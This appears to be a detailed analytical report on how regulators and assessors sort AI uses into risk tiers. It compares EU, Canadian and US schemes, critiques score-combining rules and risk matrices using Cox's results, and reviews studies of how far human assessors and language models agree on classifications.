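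The mitigation score was 29, or 38% of today's maximum mitigation score. A deduction requires 80%, so the final score stayed at 30. That is about 18% of today's maximum of 169, which would put it well within Level I. The department used version 0.10.0 of the tool, and the maximum scores may have changed since then.

At Level I, the department doesn't have to arrange a peer review, notify claimants or involve a person in each decision. The main duty specific to Level I is to publish a plain explanation of how the system works.

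The arithmetic is correct, but some of the answers are questionable. The department answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, although the programme serves people who have lost their jobs. It also rated the effect on their economic interests as "little to no impact", yet explained that in the worst case the model would label a claim "no change" when the claimant is owed more money.

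To support that rating, the department wrote that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that truly need no change, which would not show how many underpaid claimants have their claims closed by mistake. Or it could mean that 90% of the closed claims were closed correctly, which would leave 100 mistakes in every 1,000. Some of those claimants would keep overpayments, and others would never receive money they are owed.

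As safeguards, department staff check a random selection of the "no change" claims by hand, and an officer recalculates any claim when the claimant asks about it. But someone who doesn't know that a recalculation was due has no reason to ask. The answer "reversible" therefore describes what the department can do more accurately than what a claimant is likely to get.

At least two of the department's answers are hard to reconcile. In the risk questions, it said the system would connect to other IT systems, which added four points. In the mitigation questions, it said the information stays in a closed system with no connection to "any other system", which earned one mitigation point. Correcting either answer would not change the level, but the two answers show that a numerical score can look precise even when nobody has checked the answers behind it against each other.

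### The US test for "high-impact" AI

The US scheme has no points. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the White House budget office known as M-25-21, created a single upper tier called "high-impact". An AI use belongs there if it passes both parts of a test. First, the AI's output must serve as a principal basis for a decision or action. Second, that decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six kinds of interest:

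- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to things such as education, housing, insurance, credit or employment
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

A use must pass both parts, so a serious effect alone does not put it in the tier. An AI system that contributes to a decision about someone's liberty could fall outside the tier if officials rely mainly on other evidence.

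The memorandum then lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include controlling traffic systems, diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, deciding on benefits, screening job applicants and translating conversations that directly inform an agency's decision. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of each of these determinations, with its justification, as far as the law allows. The chief AI officer can reverse the determination at any time.

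The presumption applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 categories, so an agency that believes its tool only assists officials could conclude that it has nothing to rebut. Elsewhere, however, Vought requires written documentation for any use in a listed category that an official decides is not high-impact. On that reading, the agency would still have to document its conclusion. The second reading is safer, because an agency is likely to underestimate how much its officials rely on a tool.

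A high-impact use must meet seven minimum requirements: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a channel for feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. If a use does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI.

Two exceptions to these requirements leave a use's classification unchanged. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must recertify the waiver every year. Pilot projects are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them. Neither exception requires the harm to be small, so the tier alone does not show how much scrutiny a use received.

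### The three examples under each scheme

The table treats each scheme as if it covered all three of the uses introduced earlier, including those by private companies.

| AI use | EU | Canada | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk | Probably Level II or above | Presumed high-impact |
| Companion chatbot used by teenagers | Not high-risk if it works only from text; generally high-risk if it is meant to read emotions from faces or voices | No administrative decision to score | Probably not high-impact |
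| Personal agent with access to email and a payment card | High-risk if its provider sells it for general use without consistently ruling out listed uses | No single decision to score | Depends on the task |

All three schemes cover the hiring tool because their drafters were thinking about decisions that affect individuals. In the EU, selecting job applicants is on the list, and ranking them by suitability counts as profiling, so the vendor cannot claim the exemption. In the US, pre-employment screening is one of the 15 categories.

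The Canadian result is an estimate. A commercial tool that reads CVs would score many of the same points for its data as the Employment Insurance model. It would probably also score points where that model scored zero, such as on trade secrecy, unstructured data and the need for judgement. About 14 points on top of that model's 30 would put the tool in Level II.

The three schemes differ in how they treat a recruiter's check of the ranking. The EU classification stays the same, because the tool's purpose has not changed. Canada's questionnaire distinguishes between partial and full automation, so the recruiter's role is one item among 65. In the US, the recruiter's role can determine the tier, since on Kupor's reading a genuine review of the applications generally keeps a ranking tool out of the high-impact tier. The EU approach is harder to evade, because a vendor cannot reach a lower tier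 by adding a person who approves everything. The US approach gives agencies a reason to provide real human review, but someone has to check whether the review is real.

The companion chatbot mostly avoids the stricter tiers because it does not decide anything about the teenager. In the EU, a text-only companion falls into a lower tier, where the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. It moves up if its provider intends it to recognise emotions from biometric data. The European Commission counts facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. A companion could therefore be high-risk if it infers from a girl's voice that she is upset, but not if it infers this from the content of her typed messages, even though her exposure to bad advice is about the same in both cases.

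Other purposes could also bring the chatbot into a higher tier. If its maker sold it as a treatment for depression, it might count as a medical device and fall under the EU's product route. A US agency that used it to treat patients would have to presume it was high-impact. In each case, the classification depends on the service's official purpose, so it would not change if teenagers used an ordinary companion chatbot as a therapist.

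The personal agent is difficult to classify because it is unclear what should be classified. The EU classifies the whole product by what its provider has said about it, so an agent that only ever books flights could be high-risk because it was marketed broadly. The US test applies to each decision or action. An agency's agent could compare air fares without being high-impact, then become high-impact when it rejected an employee's request for a disability accommodation. Canada's questionnaire covers one project and the decision it supports, so a department would have to guess most of the answers for this agent.

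The three schemes differ even more on the Employment Insurance model. Canada places it in its lowest tier. It would probably be high-risk in the EU, whose list covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, and a prediction about a particular claim seems too specific to count as preparatory work. In the US, decisions on benefits are presumed to be high-impact, and the agency would have trouble arguing that the model is not a principal basis for closing a claim without an officer's review. Canada gives little weight to the benefits setting, which added one point, while the EU and US schemes start from it.

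### Are fixed lists really based on risk?

The best argument for a list is the certainty it gives both outsiders and the companies that build AI systems. The classification is the same in all 27 EU countries, and a rejected applicant or a journalist can see that recruitment tools are high-risk without access to anyone's internal scores. Case-by-case assessment offers much less certainty, because the classification depends on a file that the company or agency wrote about itself.

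Critics object that a list is not really based on risk. The Commission has to consider nearly all the criteria in the previous section when it adds a use to Annex III, but a provider classifying its own system considers hardly any of them. Software that ranks 12 applicants for a bakery is in the same tier as a vendor's tool that ranks two million, because the number of people affected, the severity of a mistake and the chance of correcting it make no difference. Gasiola and colleagues also pointed out that the lowest tier contains whatever is left over, whether or not anyone has judged it safe.

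One defence of this approach is that lawmakers assessed the risk of each category as a whole in advance, much as insurers charge all 19-year-old drivers more, including the careful ones. This is a reasonable defence of putting the bakery in the high-risk tier, since checking every employer's circumstances would cost more than it saved, but a weaker defence of leaving the companion chatbot out. The exemption can move a listed system down, but there is no procedure for moving a single unlisted system up. The Commission must instead amend the list for everyone, although it has to review the list every year. In the US, by contrast, a chief AI officer can decide at any time that a particular use is high-impact.

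The EU has also been slow to clarify how Annex III applies. The draft guidance runs to about 147 pages, came out more than three months late and was still a draft when the high-risk rules were originally due to take effect. Much of the difficulty comes from the exemption and from general-purpose systems, where assessors have to interpret words such as "preparatory" or read a provider's marketing as a whole. The list gives a quick and clear answer for the hiring tool, but the provider of the personal agent has to do nearly as much interpretation as it would under a general test.

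But scoring each case separately does not guarantee a better measure of risk. Canada's questionnaire asks about vulnerability, reversibility and economic harm, which are not part of the EU exemption. It still put the Employment Insurance model in the bottom tier, partly because the department judged its own clients not to be vulnerable and partly because those answers add few points to the score. A list would have covered that model without relying on the department's judgement. A list is the safer default for uses that lawmakers already know to be dangerous, and a general test is more useful for uses they did not think of.

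## Can scores on several criteria be combined into a sound ranking?

An assessor who has scored a use on several criteria still needs a rule for combining the scores. This section uses three invented examples, each scored on every criterion from 1 (least worrying) to 5 (most worrying). X is software that tells engineers at one chemical plant when to replace a pressure vessel. A mistake could kill people, but few are exposed and an engineer makes every decision. Y is a tool that ranks job applicants and gets a middling score on every criterion. Z is an app that sets reading exercises for millions of young children with little supervision, but the harm from a mistake is minor, such as a boring afternoon for a child.

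| Use | Severity | Scale | Irreversibility | Vulnerability | Autonomy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 50 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 243 |
| Z | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 100 |

Adding the scores puts Z first, multiplying them puts Y first, and judging severity before anything else puts X first, even though the facts about the three uses don't change.

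All three rules would rank one use above another if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. None of these three uses compares with another in that way, so their whole order depends on the choice of rule.

### The numbers behind the scores

The scores are ordinal, which means that a 5 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established by how much. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. Few people would multiply "high risk" by "low severity", but multiplying them looks reasonable once the words are replaced with 3 and 1.

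The five levels could just as well have other numbers, as long as the order stays the same. Krisper, for example, lists the numbering 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The table shows how the sums change under this numbering and two others.

| Numbers for the five levels | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 | 15 | 16 | Z, Y, X |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 36 | 20 | 42 | Z, X, Y |
| 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 20 | 25 | 22 | Y, Z, X |
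| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 for severity, 1 to 5 for the rest | 17 | 15 | 16 | X, Z, Y |

X overtakes Y with the doubling numbers, while Y or X comes first with the other two sets. The usual 1 to 5 scale implies that the step from 4 to 5 adds as much concern as the step from 1 to 2, while the doubling numbers imply that it adds eight times as much. Either assumption could be right for a particular criterion, but someone would have to show that it is.

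Adding scores can be defended if every step on every scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding the scores then gives the same ranking as multiplying the quantities. For example, multiplying the doubling numbers gives 512 for X, 1,024 for Y and 2,048 for Z, which is the same order as adding the original scores. The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds scores for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. The defence fails if one step means ten times as many people and another means a slightly worse injury.

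The ranking can even depend on whether high or low numbers mark the most serious risks. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 oil and gas papers that used risk matrices, according to a summary by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. Five of the papers gave the most serious risks the lowest numbers, and the rest gave them the highest. If the assessor of X, Y and Z reversed the scale in this way and multiplied, Z would score 50, X 100 and Y 243. Y would drop from first place to last, because the lowest product would now be the most serious.

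Published AI schemes do similar arithmetic. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each of the other items takes 0.5, 1 or 2. Raising frequency from 1 to 2 doubles the score, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only a third. The formula also leaves out how bad the harm is. "Severity" consists of duration and speed of onset, so a program that instantly and permanently misspelled a customer's name would get the maximum severity score. In a template for recording an analysis, disinformation has an initial score of 49, which the permitted values cannot produce (the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64). An outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*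 (2025), found it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the score for each component.

*CORTEX* (2025), another scoring scheme for AI, starts by multiplying likelihood by impact. It bases likelihood on how often a type of failure appears in an incident database compared with other types. Failures in the top quarter score 5, while rare or emerging ones may score 1 or 2. A new kind of use can therefore score low for likelihood because it is new.

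Averages, like sums, can hide important differences between risks. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated severity from 1 to 5, and dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both averaged 3.49. But the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years and the second 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may not be real. If it is, it matters a great deal, because "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths.

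In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank types of harm using only the order of severity levels, to try to avoid inventing distances between those levels. They report that the ranking stays stable when they change the number of annotations. However, they check their measure against an index that uses average ranks, which treat every step as equal. Their method also combines many reports on a single criterion, severity, so it does not establish how much weight severity should have relative to scale.

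### Cox's results on risk matrices

The best-studied combination rule is the risk matrix, a table with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating or colour, such as green for low risk and red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed mathematically whether these tables rank hazards in order of expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity.

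The first problem is poor resolution: very different hazards often get the same rating. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. The SPE summary describes a matrix whose top band starts at losses of $20 million, so a loss of $50 billion gets the same score as a loss of $20 million.

The second problem is that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first leak medium and the second high, although the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second loses ten.

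The most damaging result is that a risk matrix can give the lower rating to the hazard with the greater expected harm when probability falls as severity rises. Consider a two-by-two matrix that scores probability and severity from 0 to 1. It rates a hazard high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below 0.5, and medium otherwise. If probability always equals 0.75 minus severity, a hazard with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.20 is rated medium, and its expected harm is 0.11. A hazard with 0.375 on both is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.14.

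Those two hazards are typical of this line. Every hazard on it in the low cell has an expected harm above 0.125, and every hazard in a medium cell has less than that. An office that used the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low hazard on this line was worse would be wrong every time, while choosing at random would be right half the time. This happens because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and the matrix gives its lowest rating to the hazards whose two scores are closest to equal.

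The same thing can happen in a scheme that ignores probability. Severity and scale add up to 6 for each of X, Y and Z, but their products are 5, 9 and 5. A matrix of severity against scale that flags extreme values would include X and Z but not Y.

A regulator could reasonably worry more about a disaster than about many small harms that add up to the same total, so expected harm may be the wrong standard. That concern would justify giving extra attention to a hazard with a severity of 0.55 and a probability of 0.20, but not the ratings in Cox's example, where the matrix rates the likely but minor hazard higher.

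### Are the gravest AI harms also the rarest?

How much this matters for AI depends on whether severe harms tend to be unlikely. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in many or most settings where people use matrices, because risk management makes the worst hazards rarer. When they tested this on 12 blood-borne infections in Canada, the correlation was −0.81.

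The matrix did better than Cox's example suggests. Every infection it rated medium had a higher calculated risk than any it rated low, although risks within the low tier differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found a reversal only after they added four invented infections based on the trend in the data. A negative relation makes reversals possible, but their number depends on where the real cases fall.

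Among AI uses that reach the market, those with more severe failures probably fail less often. A company may release a music recommender that is wrong one time in five, but it would be unlikely to release a drug-dosing tool with the same error rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions a similar contrast between privacy violations and deepfake fraud, which already harm people daily, and human extinction from AI this century, which forecasters in one tournament gave a chance of roughly 3%.

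The experts' ratings in that study are less clear-cut. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional steps, but they also put substantial probability on the middle levels of harm. These figures can't settle how likelihood and severity are related, because they reflect beliefs about broad risks, not how often particular uses fail. For some products, likelihood and severity could also rise together. Giving an AI agent access to more accounts creates more chances for a mistake and makes the worst mistake more damaging.

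Cox accepted that matrices can be "very useful" when probability and severity rise together, in a passage that the information company Wolters Kluwer reproduces. An office could check whether they do by plotting probability against severity for the uses it has already assessed. If most of the uses lie along a line from likely but minor to unlikely but grave, the office should not use the matrix to choose between them.

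### Rules for designing a matrix

Cox also worked out which matrices avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, explains the three conditions:

- Every hazard in a red cell must have a higher expected harm than every hazard in a green cell.
- A small increase in probability and severity must not move a hazard straight from green to red.
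- Cells that cover similar levels of expected harm should have the same colour, at least at the two extremes.

The first condition rules out any matrix in which red touches green along an edge. Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, but cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so some of these curves cross the shared edge. Some hazards on the green side are therefore worse than some on the red side. A matrix needs at least three colours to avoid this, so one that sorts uses only into "high-risk" and "not high-risk" cannot meet the condition.

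For a three-by-three matrix with three colours and equal bands, only one pattern meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. This pattern prevents reversals between red and green, but not between yellow and either red or green.

The pattern is a serious problem for anyone worried about disasters. The bottom row covers every probability up to one in three, so a hazard with a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. So would be all the catastrophe estimates in the expert study, including the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Narrower bands at low probabilities would help, but the office would then have to work out the colours again.

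*Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors* (Baybutt, 2016) treats reversals as one of the most significant flaws of matrices in industrial process safety and discusses how to address them. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a simpler approach from drinking water plans in Alberta. Assessors assign numbers to frequency and consequence, multiply them, and place the hazard in the matrix by the product. The colours then always agree with the formula, but the result is only as good as the numbers assigned to each level.

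Weather forecasters have found another fault, in how matrices define severity. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) compares two forecasts under a rule that issues a warning when any severity category reaches a 10% probability. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, which adds up to a 27% chance of at least moderate weather, but it produces no warning. The other gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, and it produces a yellow warning.

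To fix this, they propose estimating the probability of "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme" harm, and issuing the highest warning that any of the three estimates triggers. Assessors of a companion chatbot would then estimate the chance of each level instead of having to choose between rating its typical harm and its worst. This requires three difficult estimates for every use instead of one, often without data.

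### Weights with a stated meaning

Many schemes multiply each score by a weight before adding, or build weights into the points, as Canada's questionnaire does. A weight should reflect how much one criterion matters relative to another, but published weights often come without a reason. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) examines a US Army matrix that gives consequence a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4, with no explanation. The scores printed in the matrix are weighted sums, and an almost certain "marginal" loss and an unlikely "catastrophic" one both score 3.2. Wall describes the Army as multiplying the two weighted scores instead, but that would scale every result by 0.24, so the weights would not affect the ranking.

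Whether those two losses deserve equal concern is a question of values. Wall argues that risk scores are meaningless unless the decision maker has said how much each outcome matters. In a simulation of earthquake costs, the same forecast counted as a significant or an insignificant risk depending on the cost from which the decision maker measured losses.

A panel can set weights more soundly by describing the two ends of each scale concretely, then judging how much a move from the bottom to the top of one scale would matter compared with the same move on another. Decision analysts call this swing weighting, and researchers have used it to score the harms of drugs. Suppose a panel gives severity 40 points, scale 25, irreversibility 15, and vulnerability and autonomy 10 each. A use gets all of a criterion's points for a 5, none for a 1, and a proportionate share for ratings in between. X then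 scores 57.5, Y 50 and Z 42.5.

Suppose the panel had assumed that a 5 for scale meant 100,000 people, but learns that it means 10 million and doubles the weight on scale to 50 points. X still scores 57.5, but Y rises to 62.5 and Z to 67.5, which reverses the order. A weight only makes sense for the range of outcomes that its scores cover, so an office that redefines its bands has to set the weights again.

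This method deals with the relabelling problem only if the scores between the ends also have a meaning, so the panel must decide whether a 3 is halfway between a 1 and a 5. A common unit can sometimes help. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* suggests that a single matrix can cover different kinds of loss if assessors express them all in common terms, such as money. That works for repair bills, but if the panel put a price on a child's lost privacy or a wrongful arrest, people would dispute the price instead of the weights.

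An alternative is to show how the ranking changes with the weights. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that combines an AI model's safety score *s* with its capability score *c*, both out of 100:

score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user chooses the weight *w*, from 0, where only safety counts, to 1, where only low capability counts. Suppose one model scores 90 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 70 and 20. The first has the better result when *w* is below about 0.27, and the second does when *w* is above that. A regulator can use a dashboard like this to see which rankings stay the same across the weights people disagree about, though not to determine which weight is right.

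Weighted sums can still be useful. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple linear models can outperform intuition if their predictions are checked against actual outcomes. This checking matters more than the formula, but it is not yet possible for a new AI use.

Even an accurate ranking may be a poor guide to which uses to review. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that when the benefits of actions are correlated, the actions at the top of a priority list may not be the best set to take. Suppose the top two uses are the same diagnostic model at two hospitals, and the office can do only two reviews. The first review will reveal most of what the second would, so the office may learn more by reviewing the model at one hospital and the third use on its list.

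### Override rules

An override rule lets an extreme value on one criterion decide the tier. NVIDIA applies such a rule before it calculates any hazard scores. An assessor rates a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5 each, and the highest rating sets the tier. For a tier 5 model, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment.

Under this rule, low scores on other criteria cannot offset a high one. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities lands in tier 5 even if its intended use is entertainment. Relabelling the levels doesn't change the ranking, as long as the same labels apply to all three criteria. But the rule assumes that a 5 for autonomy deserves as much concern as a 5 for capabilities, so a program that counts stock on shop shelves also reaches tier 5 if it acts as an agent without a user's approval.

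The main drawback of an override is that it can flag a large number of uses. Suppose a scheme has five unrelated criteria and each gives its top score of 5 to 10% of uses. A rule that flags any use with at least one 5 will flag 41% of them. If a 4 is enough, and 30% of uses get a 4 or 5 on each criterion, the rule will flag 83%. With 20 criteria, even the stricter rule flags 88%. Real criteria overlap, so the same uses get several high scores and these figures are lower in practice. But an office that can examine only 50 uses out of 1,000 would still have to rank the flagged ones, and would need another combination rule to do so.

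The rule also misses harm that builds up across several criteria. It flags X and Z, which have two 5s each, but clears Y, which has none. Judging severity first has a similar fault, since a harm rated 4 that could reach ten people always ranks above one rated 3 that could reach ten million.

A narrower override is easier to defend. If the rule requires a 5 on both severity and irreversibility, it flags only X, and it can never flag more uses than a rule that requires a 5 on severity alone. But an assessor can then remove the automatic review by lowering just one of those scores to 4. The office should therefore define a 5 on each criterion by concrete outcomes, such as a death or a permanent disability, and have a second person check any 4 on either criterion.

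That leaves Y and Z. To choose between them, the office has to decide how many dull afternoons for children are as bad as wrongly rejecting one job applicant, and then estimate how many of each to expect.

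## Do different assessors put the same AI use in the same tier?

Assessors who apply the same scheme tend to agree on clear cases, such as software that ranks job applicants, and often disagree on harder ones. Few studies have measured agreement directly. Most related studies count how many AI uses fall into each tier or survey whether people find the rules clear, and neither method shows whether two assessors would put the same use in the same tier.

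### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors, A and B, sort the same 100 uses into a high and a low tier.

| | B says high | B says low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says high | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A says low | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 uses, which sounds good. But both of them put most uses in the low tier, so they would often agree even if neither had read the files. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "high" about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.17) and both say "low" about 68% of the time (0.82 × 0.83), for a total of 71%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from that level towards perfect agreement:

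kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low kappa here comes from disagreement about the high tier, which contains the uses that matter most. At least one assessor put 25 uses in that tier, but the assessors agreed on only 10 of them, so the tier of the other 15 depends on who assesses them.

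Raw agreement can be high even when assessors don't agree on which uses to flag. If A clears all 100 uses and B flags 10, they agree on 90%, but kappa is 0. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts rated 37 legal requirements that a software tool had drafted. Pairs of experts agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a requirement passed. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two assessors, was between −0.13 and 0.16. Nearly every score was a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so the scores hardly distinguished one requirement from another.

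Kappa has its own weaknesses, especially in small studies. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven items on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.74 when small disagreements counted for much less. Under a common convention, the first figure is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial", although both describe the same 14 ratings. Changing a single rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13.

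Krippendorff proposed a stricter standard for his alpha, with values above 0.8 counting as satisfactory and values below 0.67 as too low for even tentative conclusions. For comparison, four raters in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into three types and reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.69. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements that needed technical judgement. They could all read the full legal text they were sorting, whereas an assessor of an AI use also has to establish the facts about a product.

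### Sixteen people and eight AI uses

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct test of AI classification. Its 16 participants worked in AI-related fields, and seven had a legal background. Each read one-sentence descriptions of eight AI uses and put each use in one of the draft AI Act's four tiers: prohibited, high, limited or minimal risk. They sorted the first four using only the relevant parts of the draft law, then the other four using a decision tree of up to 12 questions.

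Four of the eight uses were meant to be obvious: a spam filter, a chatbot, software that recognises patients' emotions, and the biometric identification of political protesters. Participants classified these correctly in 21 of 32 answers (65.6%) without the tree and 23 of 32 (71.9%) with it. Practice could explain the two extra correct answers, because everyone used the tree second. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier report on the same experiment, *Tough Decisions?*, that participants learned as they went.

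Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low throughout.

| Group | Type of use | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Obvious | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| All 16 | Hard | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Legal background | Obvious | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Legal background | Hard | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| No legal background | Obvious | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| No legal background | Hard | 0.16 | −0.03 |

None of these figures comes close to 0.67. The tree raised agreement on the obvious uses among people without legal training, but it lowered agreement on the hard ones in both groups. One possible reason is its opening question, which asks whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. Two people who answer it differently follow different branches, and answering the remaining questions carefully won't bring them back together.

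The participants' explanations support this. One hard case was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going for longer. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and should be prohibited. Others thought it would benefit drivers and employers, and called it high-risk. Participants also disagreed on whether a social robot for autistic children should be ruled out because the children are vulnerable or accepted because it helps them. Several people with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited, so the tier depended partly on the assessor's profession.

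The experiment probably understates how well assessors could do. Participants took about 100 seconds per use, some complained that they had to guess a system's purpose and what data it used, and the law was still a draft. But a third of the answers were wrong even on the obvious uses, which the draft discussed.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues ran a much smaller test under the current Act, in which their five experts also judged the tiers of two real systems. All five called a tool that ranks CVs high-risk. The researchers chose the second system, which outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics, because its classification was debatable. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. The experts had already seen the software tool's answer, "high-risk", which may have made them more likely to agree. Two commented that the system's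 documentation didn't settle the point that determined its tier.

### Unclear rules and missing facts

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, reviewed 106 AI systems under the drafts of the Act in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It put 19 of them (18%) in the high-risk tier and 44 (42%) in the low-risk tier, thought one might be prohibited, and could not decide on the remaining 42 (40%). The results varied greatly by type of work. Nine of the ten personnel systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

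One team produced these labels, so they don't measure disagreement between assessors, but they suggest how much there could have been. If two assessors had to guess on each of the 42 unclear systems, they would disagree on about 21 of them, a fifth of the whole sample.

Many of the doubts were about wording. appliedAI could not tell whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair counts as a "safety component" if it isn't part of the machine, or if a backup would prevent an accident. It was also unsure whether national or European definitions of critical infrastructure applied. The 2026 amendment and the European Commission's draft guidelines have since dealt with some of these questions.

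Researchers at the University of Kaiserslautern were unsure about far fewer systems. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combined the 106 systems with 535 that the Kaiserslautern team had classified. Only about one in ten of the 641 was unclear, so the Kaiserslautern team must have left just a few percent of its own systems undecided. Its systems may have been easier to classify, or the team may have been more willing to commit itself. It would have helped to show which if the two teams had exchanged 50 systems, but the database contains no such comparison.

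In other cases, the rule is clear but the assessor lacks a fact needed to apply it. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) could not classify 69 of the 628 German AI startups it assessed from their public descriptions. For example, software that plans work shifts might be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but high-risk if it relies on the characteristics of individual employees, and a sales page may omit which it uses. An assessor might be able to get this fact by calling the company, but not from better legal guidance.

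### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Most classification under the AI Act will happen inside companies. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied 78 employees of an international company with more than 100,000 staff, who classified AI systems using an online questionnaire based on the final text of the Act. In a trial phase, 11 employees each classified a system from their own work while researchers watched. The other 67 then used the questionnaire on their own.

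Only half of the trial participants who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help, even though the researchers had sometimes explained things during the sessions. Of the 67 later users, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question. Nine of those 21 named the same question, which asks whether the product falls under any of about 20 other EU laws and needs an outside assessment under that law. Answering it properly requires detailed knowledge of those laws, which few software developers have.

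Watching participants work also revealed mistakes that a survey would have missed. When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, and so often chose the wrong tier. Others risked a less visible error because machinery law defined "safety component" differently from the AI Act, so an engineer who knew the older definition could confidently give the wrong answer.

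The study doesn't measure consistency, because each person classified a different system. Confidence doesn't show consistency either, since two people can both be sure of their answers and still disagree. The company could easily have measured agreement by asking a second employee to classify each of the 67 systems from the same description.

### Language models as assessors

An office whose reviewers disagree might ask a language model to sort its files. For the German startups, appliedAI Institute for Europe had five now-superseded models vote on each use, with ties going to the lower tier. Two human reviewers then checked the result. The models' label matched the final one for 89.6% of the 559 startups that received a definite tier. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.84, far higher than the agreement between the people in Hanif and colleagues' experiment.

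The two figures are not comparable, because the reviewers saw the models' label before deciding and recorded it as final if neither objected. Of the 58 labels that the reviewers changed, 57 moved to a lower tier, including 49 from high-risk to low-risk, and none moved up to high-risk. The models may simply have tended to overstate risk. But reviewers may also check a high-risk label more closely than a lower one, in which case both the models and the reviewers could have missed some high-risk startups. Having the reviewers classify a random sample without seeing any label would have tested this.

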